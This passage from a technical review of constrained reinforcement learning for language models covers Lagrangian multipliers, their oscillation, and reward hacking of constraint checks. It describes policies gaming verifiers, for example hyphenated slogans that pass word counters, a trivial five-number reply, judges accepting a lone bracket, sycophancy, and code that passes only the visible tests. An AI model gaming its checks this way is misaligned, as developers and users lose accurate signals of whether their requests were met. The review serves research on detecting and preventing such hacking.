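| 1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Quadrupling the word limit's multiplier only doubles its effective weight, and it also halves the phrase's effective weight, even though the phrase's multiplier is still 1. If the phrase is then missing more often, its multiplier will rise too, which reduces the word limit's effective weight.

The denominator divides quality and the phrase equally, so the balance between them stays the same within this group, though it changes over training as a whole. In a group where every slogan is short enough, the phrase has an effective weight of 0.29 whatever the word limit's multiplier is. The policy therefore learns about the phrase mainly from prompts whose word limits are easy or never met.

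The fix is to standardise each score separately and apply the multipliers afterwards:

$$A = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{C_k}.$$

The effective weights are now the multipliers. Because of the softmax, raising one still lowers the others, but by a known amount that doesn't depend on the spreads in each group. MO-GRPO and GDPO use the same combination, except that here the weights respond to a target.

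### What the fix gives up

Girgis and colleagues admit that their fix, standardising separately, does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. Combining before standardising follows that objective more closely. For any one group, its update points in the Lagrangian's direction, and only the step size differs. Standardising separately also changes the direction, because it divides each cost by its own spread.

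Because the spread varies between prompts, dividing by it penalizes a violation more in a group where it is rare than in one where half the texts share it, whereas the Lagrangian would penalize it equally in both. If the spread were the same in every group, the division would do no harm, since a smaller multiplier could offset it.

The fix keeps the target rate, because the multiplier still responds to the actual violation rate and can't settle while that rate is above the target. But it doesn't guarantee that the policy writes as well as possible at that violation rate. Girgis and colleagues defend the fix by arguing that it makes training more stable, a claim that experiments have to test.

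### The mathematical reasoning experiment

The experiment closest to writing under constraints used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The main reward was for brevity, and the constraints were that the answer be correct, follow the required format and be a valid integer. The format and integer constraints had to hold 99% of the time. The target for correct answers was 75% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest, because a model can't meet a target beyond its ability.

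They compared the fixed version with the one that combines rewards first, with GDPO, and with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds multipliers to PPO.

| Model size | Method | Tokens | Format | Integer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | PPO-Lagrangian | 347 | 88.6% | 93.5% | 60.4% |
| | GDPO | 297 | 95.3% | 98.1% | 62.9% |
| | Constrained GRPO, combined first | 247 | 93.4% | 94.1% | 64.0% |
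| | Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 293 | 95.3% | 96.6% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | PPO-Lagrangian | 753 | 75.9% | 86.7% | 64.2% |
| | GDPO | 330 | 91.1% | 97.7% | 77.0% |
| | Constrained GRPO, combined first | 335 | 96.5% | 96.8% | 75.1% |
| | Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 350 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | PPO-Lagrangian | 328 | 98.0% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| | GDPO | 127 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 76.8% |
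| | Constrained GRPO, combined first | 120 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| | Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 257 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

Standardising first gave more correct answers than combining first at every model size, by 7.2, 5.1 and 15.6 percentage points. This is good support for the fix, since the two versions differ only in the order of the steps. The failure was clearest in the largest model, which shortened its answers to about 120 tokens and solved fewer than 77% of the problems under both GDPO and combining first. With standardising first, it used about twice as many tokens and solved 88.7%.

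The lead over GDPO is harder to interpret. GDPO doesn't adjust its weights to meet a target, so it might have done better with a larger weight on correctness, or with Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward, which credits brevity only when the answer is right.

PPO-Lagrangian did about as well as Constrained GRPO on the largest model but much worse on the two smaller ones, so multipliers alone don't ensure a good result.

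The models also missed many of their targets on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues report that training met every threshold and call the difference at test time small. The fixed version missed seven of its nine targets, two of them by 0.3 points or less, and its correctness fell short by 3.8, 9.8 and 6.3 points. If the statement about training also covers the combined version, that version's largest model dropped from at least 95% correct in training to 73.1% on the test problems. A multiplier controls the violation rate on the training prompts, so a designer who needs a 5% rate in use should probably aim lower in training.

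### The gridworld and driving experiments

In a simple simulated task, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and was allowed to step on lava or run its battery low at most 1% of the time. With combined rewards, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, and the agent reached the goal less reliably. With separately standardised rewards, the rates rose towards the 1% limit, which gave the agent more freedom to reach the goal. The spreads thus made the penalties too strong in this task, but too weak in the slogan example.

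The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model and a benchmark that scores planned trajectories from 0 to 1. The constraints were avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction, each with a 99% target. On the real scenes, the fixed version scored 0.774 and the combined version 0.743, both up from 0.651 before reinforcement learning. In the combined version, the weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but that constraint never reached its target in training, while progress along the route kept improving. On harder, synthetic scenes, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.536 and the fixed version 0.516.

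Girgis and colleagues also trained directly on the benchmark score, which works like a gate because any serious violation sets it to zero. The resulting model scored 0.612 on real scenes, lower than the starting model. They suggest that zero rewards removed too much of the training signal, and they chose 99% targets over absolute limits for this reason. Gates don't always fail, since CGPO's optimisers use one without a multiplier and prevented a collapse in programming. Gates seem riskiest when the policy often breaks the rules at the start of training, and Girgis and colleagues' starting model left the drivable area in about a fifth of the scenes.

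### Oscillating multipliers

A multiplier rises as long as violations exceed the target, so it peaks just as the policy reaches the target. The penalty is then often stronger than necessary, and violations fall well below the target before the multiplier comes down. With a tolerated violation rate of 5% and a step size of 0.5, the multiplier can rise by up to 0.475 per step but fall by at most 0.025. An overshoot of 1.0 therefore takes at least 40 steps to undo, during which quality suffers.

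Moskovitz and colleagues note that, even under favourable assumptions, alternating updates of this kind guarantee only that the averages of the policies and multipliers over training converge. The two-slogan policy, for example, could alternate between always and never writing the long slogan and still have the right violation rate on average. But a developer releases only one policy, usually the last, and that policy would write the long slogan either always or never.

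Their own runs oscillated. All-PPO oscillated most, probably because it maximises the same rewards that its constraints limit. Averaging over several runs can hide these swings. Even ξ-PPO had one run become unstable after about twice the normal training time, when its METEOR score fell below the target and its evaluation score dropped too. Beigi and colleagues say their multiplier guarantees that hacking stays under its cap "at convergence", so the guarantee doesn't cover a run that keeps oscillating.

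Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the problem in practice by keeping the multipliers within fixed bounds and giving their updates little momentum. Momentum had kept a multiplier high long after the policy met its target. They also measured violations from the rewards earned, since PPO's predictions of reward were inaccurate early in training. Their earlier algorithm, ReLOAD, guarantees that the final policy converges, but they did not use it on text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, which cannot oscillate but does not adjust automatically.

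### Targets that no policy can meet

If a target is out of reach, the plain multiplier keeps rising, and the penalty eventually outweighs quality. The softmax version keeps the weights bounded, but the weight on the impossible constraint approaches 1 and all the other weights approach 0. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on all the others.

A tolerated rate of zero has a similar effect even when the constraint is achievable. The gap $\hat V - 0$ is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Verifier errors can also make a modest target impossible, because they put a lower limit on the measured violation rate. If that limit is 5% and the target is 1%, the multiplier will rise indefinitely.

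Both papers handle this by choosing easier targets. Girgis and colleagues matched the correctness target to the model's size. They also suggest tightening targets gradually during training, but did not test this. Moskovitz and colleagues found that their automatic search proposed impossible combinations, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They started the search near the untrained model's scores and abandoned any target that a run hadn't reached within an eighth of its training steps. For a writing task, a designer could first measure how often the untrained model complies, then set a slightly stricter target and tighten it as the policy improves.

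### An average that tolerates failure on hard prompts

A policy can meet a target violation rate of 5% while failing badly on one kind of request. Suppose one prompt in ten asks for a slogan of at most 15 words, and the policy exceeds that limit half the time but always keeps to the longer limits in the other prompts. Its overall violation rate is exactly 5%, so the multiplier stops rising.

With GRPO, the multiplier can also penalize the wrong prompts. Groups in which every text violates the constraint count towards the average and raise the multiplier, but the larger penalty affects only prompts where some texts already comply. The policy may then become overcautious on moderately difficult limits to make up for the ones it never meets.

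Dai and colleagues' stated aim was for every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee safety for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead, knowing this was a compromise.

Later papers propose stricter versions:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for having no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and seeks to provide one. This would help with a gap between training and test results like the one on GSM8K, but a policy that satisfies an average with high confidence can still fail on one kind of prompt.
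- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which replaces the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Such a condition could stop very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. It would add nothing for a pass/fail limit if it pools all prompts, because the violation rate already determines the distribution.
- *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to the individual answer and counts a response as safe only if its own cost is at most zero.

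Constrained GRPO allows several constraints, so a simpler, partial remedy for word limits could be to give limits under 20 words their own target and multiplier. In the example, the violation rate for short limits would then be 50% against a target of 5%, so their multiplier would keep rising. However, the designer has to know in advance which prompts are hard, and each added category leaves fewer texts per batch for estimating each violation rate.

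## When the constraint check itself is gamed

Penalties, gates and multipliers all depend on a verifier's result, so a text that the verifier wrongly passes defeats all of them. If a program counts words by splitting a slogan at its spaces, a 19-word slogan with hyphens in place of five spaces counts as 14 words and passes a 15-word limit. The readability metric that rewarded English text in a Japanese translation task failed in much the same way, because the text satisfied the check without serving its purpose.

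A policy can also meet a constraint fully while neglecting the task. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a frontier model. Three judge models gave its answer to a plain request an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The reply contains exactly five numbers, so a more accurate verifier would not help. Wang and colleagues note that program checks cover little of what the user wants, although people often assume they are safe from reward hacking because they are objective.

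### Training on instructions that a program can check

The standard demonstration comes from Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). They added up to six constraints to each ordinary request, using IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones. A short program checked each constraint, and they trained the policy with GRPO, rewarding each text with a weighted sum of the constraints it met. They also built IFBench, whose 300 prompts test the policy only on constraint types absent from training.

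The main model was Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained on preference pairs. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of the model's chat answers.

| Training of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for the middle IFBench score, but its tables give 44.6.)

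Training on the verifier reward did teach the model something general. On IFBench's word-level constraints, such as using only words with a prime number of letters, accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. But the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12.2 points. Scores on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 2.3 points, so the model had kept its general abilities but learned to put the constraint first. In one example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and wanted the answer to include certain words and some highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never discussed the flower shop.

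Some loss of quality is unavoidable with constraints like these. Nobody can write a good tiramisu recipe without repeating a word, and a judge who sees the request for a recipe but not the constraint will mark the result down. Yoon and colleagues provide a way to distinguish this unavoidable loss from neglect of quality. They trained three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on Pyatkin and colleagues' data, and trained two of them both with and without a reasoning stage. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the quality rating given by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

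Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training. The constraint can't explain that drop, because the model had already met it with a better text before training. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts that went from failing to passing, and part of that drop may come from complying with the constraint. Quality fell most under word-level constraints, where answers also became much shorter.

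### Rewarding the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to add a preference reward. A reward model scored each text, and the final reward $F$ depended on whether that score $S$ exceeded 7, which was about its average:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $V$ is the verifier reward. This recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2, but it kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the new model as slightly worse at following instructions, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench.

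The two runs were not matched. The run with the preference reward lasted 1,100 steps with 8 texts per prompt, whereas the usual setup was about 2,000 steps with 16, so shorter training may explain part of the difference. The formula may also explain some of it. If each constraint adds 1 to $V$, a well-written text that meets one of two constraints gets 2 and a poor text that meets both gets 1.5, so good writing raises the reward as much as meeting one and a half constraints.

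Yoon and colleagues' own method, CALIF, needs no reward model. It measures how likely the starting model would be to write the text if the request had no constraints. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the constraints and once without, and the likelihoods of these two answers set a lower and an upper bound. A text that falls between these bounds and meets at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1. A text above the upper bound gets no reward at all.

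The upper bound is there because models can exploit likelihood too. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded it directly, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to repeat itself. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With both bounds, constraint satisfaction averaged 34.64% and quality averaged 4.59 across the five settings. CALIF protected quality but gave up more than half of the gain in compliance. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, barely above the untrained model's 22.22%, while CALIF reached 28.78% at similar quality.

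### What programs and language models get wrong

Programs are better than language models at verifying anything they can count, as the ComplexBench comparison with human annotators showed. *VerIF* (2025) also finds programs more accurate on keywords and length, but finds language models more accurate on softer requirements. Combining the two worked best overall.

Whether a checker wrongly passes or wrongly fails texts matters as well as how often it errs. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared a program that checked mathematics answers with a blind manual audit. The two agreed on 195 of 200 answers, and the program rejected the other five, which were correct but in the wrong format. When a program like this errs, it mostly rejects good texts, which wastes training signal but gives the policy no way to cheat.

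Language models used as judges make more dangerous mistakes. Lyu and colleagues gave such judges empty or meaningless strings as answers to 471 mathematics problems and counted how often they marked them correct.

| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
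| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |

A judge's ordinary accuracy doesn't show how easily it can be fooled. The second judge in the table is a version of the third trained specifically for verification. It is more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, yet it accepts a lone bracket almost five times as often. Size isn't a reliable guide either, since the smallest judge is among the hardest to fool.

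These judges grade mathematics and have a reference answer to compare against. There is little reason to expect a judge of humorous tone to do better without one.

### How a 5% error grows

A false-pass rate of 5% can do more harm than it suggests, because training does not weight all passing texts equally. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 slogans under a word limit, and the verifier passes every slogan within the limit and 5% of those over it. Suppose also that good writing is easier without the limit, so 40% of the slogans over it get a high quality score, compared with only 10% of those within it.

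| Slogans | Policy complies half the time: compliant, violating | Share violating | Policy complies a tenth of the time: compliant, violating | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500, 500 | 50% | 100, 900 | 90% |
| Passed by the verifier | 500, 25 | 4.8% | 100, 45 | 31% |
| Passed, with high quality | 50, 10 | 16.7% | 10, 18 | 64% |

Training reinforces the slogans in the last row most strongly. One in six of them breaks the limit when the policy complies half the time, and nearly two in three do when it complies a tenth of the time, although the verifier is no less accurate.

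The problem may then grow, depending on why the verifier errs. If its errors are random, a violating slogan fails 95% of the time however the policy writes it, so training continues to discourage violations. If the verifier errs whenever a slogan contains hyphens, the policy can learn to use hyphens. Wahi notes that the policy need not understand the verifier's weakness, because favouring high-scoring texts is enough.

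Suppose 2.5% of the policy's slogans are hyphenated at first and 50% are compliant, a ratio of 1 to 20. If the hyphenated slogans' higher quality raises this ratio by 10% per training step, the two kinds become equally common after 32 steps. If ordinary violations have disappeared by then, the verifier passes every slogan even though half are too long.

Difficult prompts are the most exposed to verifier errors. If a limit is so tight that all 16 slogans in a group break it, a verifier with a 5% random error rate has a 56% chance of passing at least one of them. A single false pass in such a group gets a standardised score of +3.87. Discarding groups in which every text fails makes the problem worse, because the only groups left for that prompt are those with a false pass.

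Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. When the judge accepted a trick, its advantage was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, where few answers passed, and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

Multiplying how often the policy writes a trick by how often the judge accepts it also predicted which trick the policy would exploit first. At 256 texts per step, a trick that appears in 4% of texts and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.3% of texts and passes 90% of the time earns fewer than one. The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 exploited runs, but the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Designers should therefore sample the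 policy to see what it tends to write, as well as audit the judge.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The original policy produced one of the 14 kinds of trick in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce them, in most runs by replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with tricks. Three control runs that skipped this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. In six further runs, tricks made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and the policy exploited the judge in all six.

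### Searching for exploits before training

Lyu and colleagues tested tricks that other researchers had already published. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train one model to find new ones. Their Hacker is a language model that learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A second, small network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a text is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

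$$R + 0.5 \log A,$$

with a KL penalty, so it gains by finding texts that score well and also escape the Auditor.

Not every high-scoring text from the Hacker is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues use two criteria to choose examples for the Auditor. The text must score higher than the answer human annotators preferred. The shift in activations from the rejected answer to the text must also point in a different direction from the shift from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The Auditor trains on these texts and on preferred answers, while the Hacker keeps adapting.

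The finished Auditor then gates the reward for the real policy:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

In one test on texts with similarly high rewards, the Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for genuine texts and 0.21 for exploits. At $\gamma = 2$, a text scoring 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one scoring 0.21 keeps 4%. This works only if rewards are positive, because multiplying a negative reward by 0.04 would raise it.

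Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), excess length, and code that passes visible tests without solving the problem. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Average length | Gamed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's texts | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
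| PPO with the gated reward | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

The gate had little effect on usefulness. Helpfulness was 78.6 with the gate and 79.2 with ordinary PPO, and the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose slightly. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's texts gave 64% to 85% of the improvement by itself, so the search for exploits seems to matter more than the gate. That is encouraging for word limits and formats, which a program can check. Such a program has no activations for an Auditor to read, but a designer can still train a model to attack it and then fix the flaws the model finds.

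The paper leaves some doubt about how accurate the Auditor is. For sycophancy, it reports error rates of 6.8% and 8.6%. A detector with those error rates would rank a random genuine text above a random exploit at least 85% of the time, but the paper reports 82%. The same mismatch appears for the other two problems, so the figures must come from different test sets.

The Auditor also stays fixed once the real policy starts training, so it may miss exploits that the Hacker never found. Beigi and colleagues expect it to work anyway, because the Hacker tried harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would. But in their transfer tests, an Auditor trained on sycophancy or length did little better than chance at detecting gamed code. None of the experiments involved limits stated by a user. The method needs access to the reward model's internals.

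### Constraint decomposition

Paunova (2025), in *Constraint Decomposition for Multi-Objective Instruction-Following in Large Language Models*, claims that splitting the reward makes it harder to exploit. Four reward models each score one aspect of a text, namely correctness, structure, format, or safety and tone. Correctness and structure are added together, poor format reduces their total by at most 20%, and a text that fails the safety check gets −5. Paunova reports 73.8% accuracy on IFEval, compared with 41.2% for training with a single reward model.

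The evidence is unreliable. The paper gives the accuracy of a simple sum of the four scores as 68.2% in the text but 58.7% in a table. It reports 89.4% accuracy for prompts with one or two constraints, 76.8% for three or four, and lower figures for larger numbers of constraints, up to seven or more. But IFEval prompts have at most three, so the overall accuracy should be between 76.8% and 89.4%, not the reported 73.8%. The paper's means and standard deviations imply an effect size of about 19, not the stated 8.97. The paper supports its claim about reward hacking with an argument but no measurements.

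The design would not suit a hard limit in any case, because it deducts at most 20% for format. The 19-word slogan would keep at least 7.2 of its 9.0 points and still beat the dull but compliant slogan, which scores 7.0.

### Measuring with something other than the training check

A benchmark that uses the training verifier has the same flaws. If a policy learns to cheat the verifier's word count with hyphenated slogans, it will also pass a test that counts words the same way, and will appear to comply perfectly.

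Even a benchmark with correct checks can mislead if it closely resembles the training data. Using the same prompts and starting model, Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of compliant and non-compliant texts. GRPO led by 10.0 points on IFEval, whose constraint types appeared in training, but by only 1.3 points on IFBench, whose constraint types did not.

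Held-out constraints can also be new values of a type used in training. In another experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on one range of values and tested it on another, for example training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. The model did consistently worse than one trained on the test range. A designer who cares about 15-word slogans could hold back some word limits from training and compare the results.

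Testing a policy on new constraints reveals whether it has memorised particular checks, but not whether it neglects the task. IFBench would count the five-number reply as a success. Yoon and colleagues report that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction following with IFBench's constraint scores alone. Among the frontier models they tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to produce lower-quality responses.

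On three benchmarks that also test whether the text answers the request, however, verifier-only training improved on the starting model in just 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF did so in 40. Verifier-only training regularly did well only on format, the measure closest to what the training programs checked. RLMR's verifier-only run, by contrast, had the best score on ComplexBench but the fewest wins for writing, so a high score on a broad checklist doesn't guarantee good text either.

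*IFDECORATOR* (2025) combines two kinds of check. One tests whether a text serves the intent of the instruction, and it contributes to training. The other is a set of tripwires, which test for known tricks but never affect the reward, so training gives the policy no incentive to evade them.

The same reasoning applies to judge models. Yoon and colleagues also trained Tülu 3 with a bonus for texts that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated highly. The judge used the same instructions as their final quality rating. This version was rated higher for quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23). But on a separate benchmark, FollowBench, it scored below the untrained model on all three measures, though by little more than the variation between runs. Some of its quality gain may therefore be specific to those instructions. A separate judge should use a different model and prompt from the training judge,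 but it may still share common faults, such as a preference for longer answers.

People are slower and more expensive than automated checks, but they can notice a trick that nobody thought to test for. They don't need to read many texts. If 5% of the texts that pass the verifier break the limit, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the texts with the highest rewards is more efficient, because selection concentrates the false passes there. Raters should judge separately whether each text keeps to the limit and whether it answers the request, since a single overall preference would mix the two.
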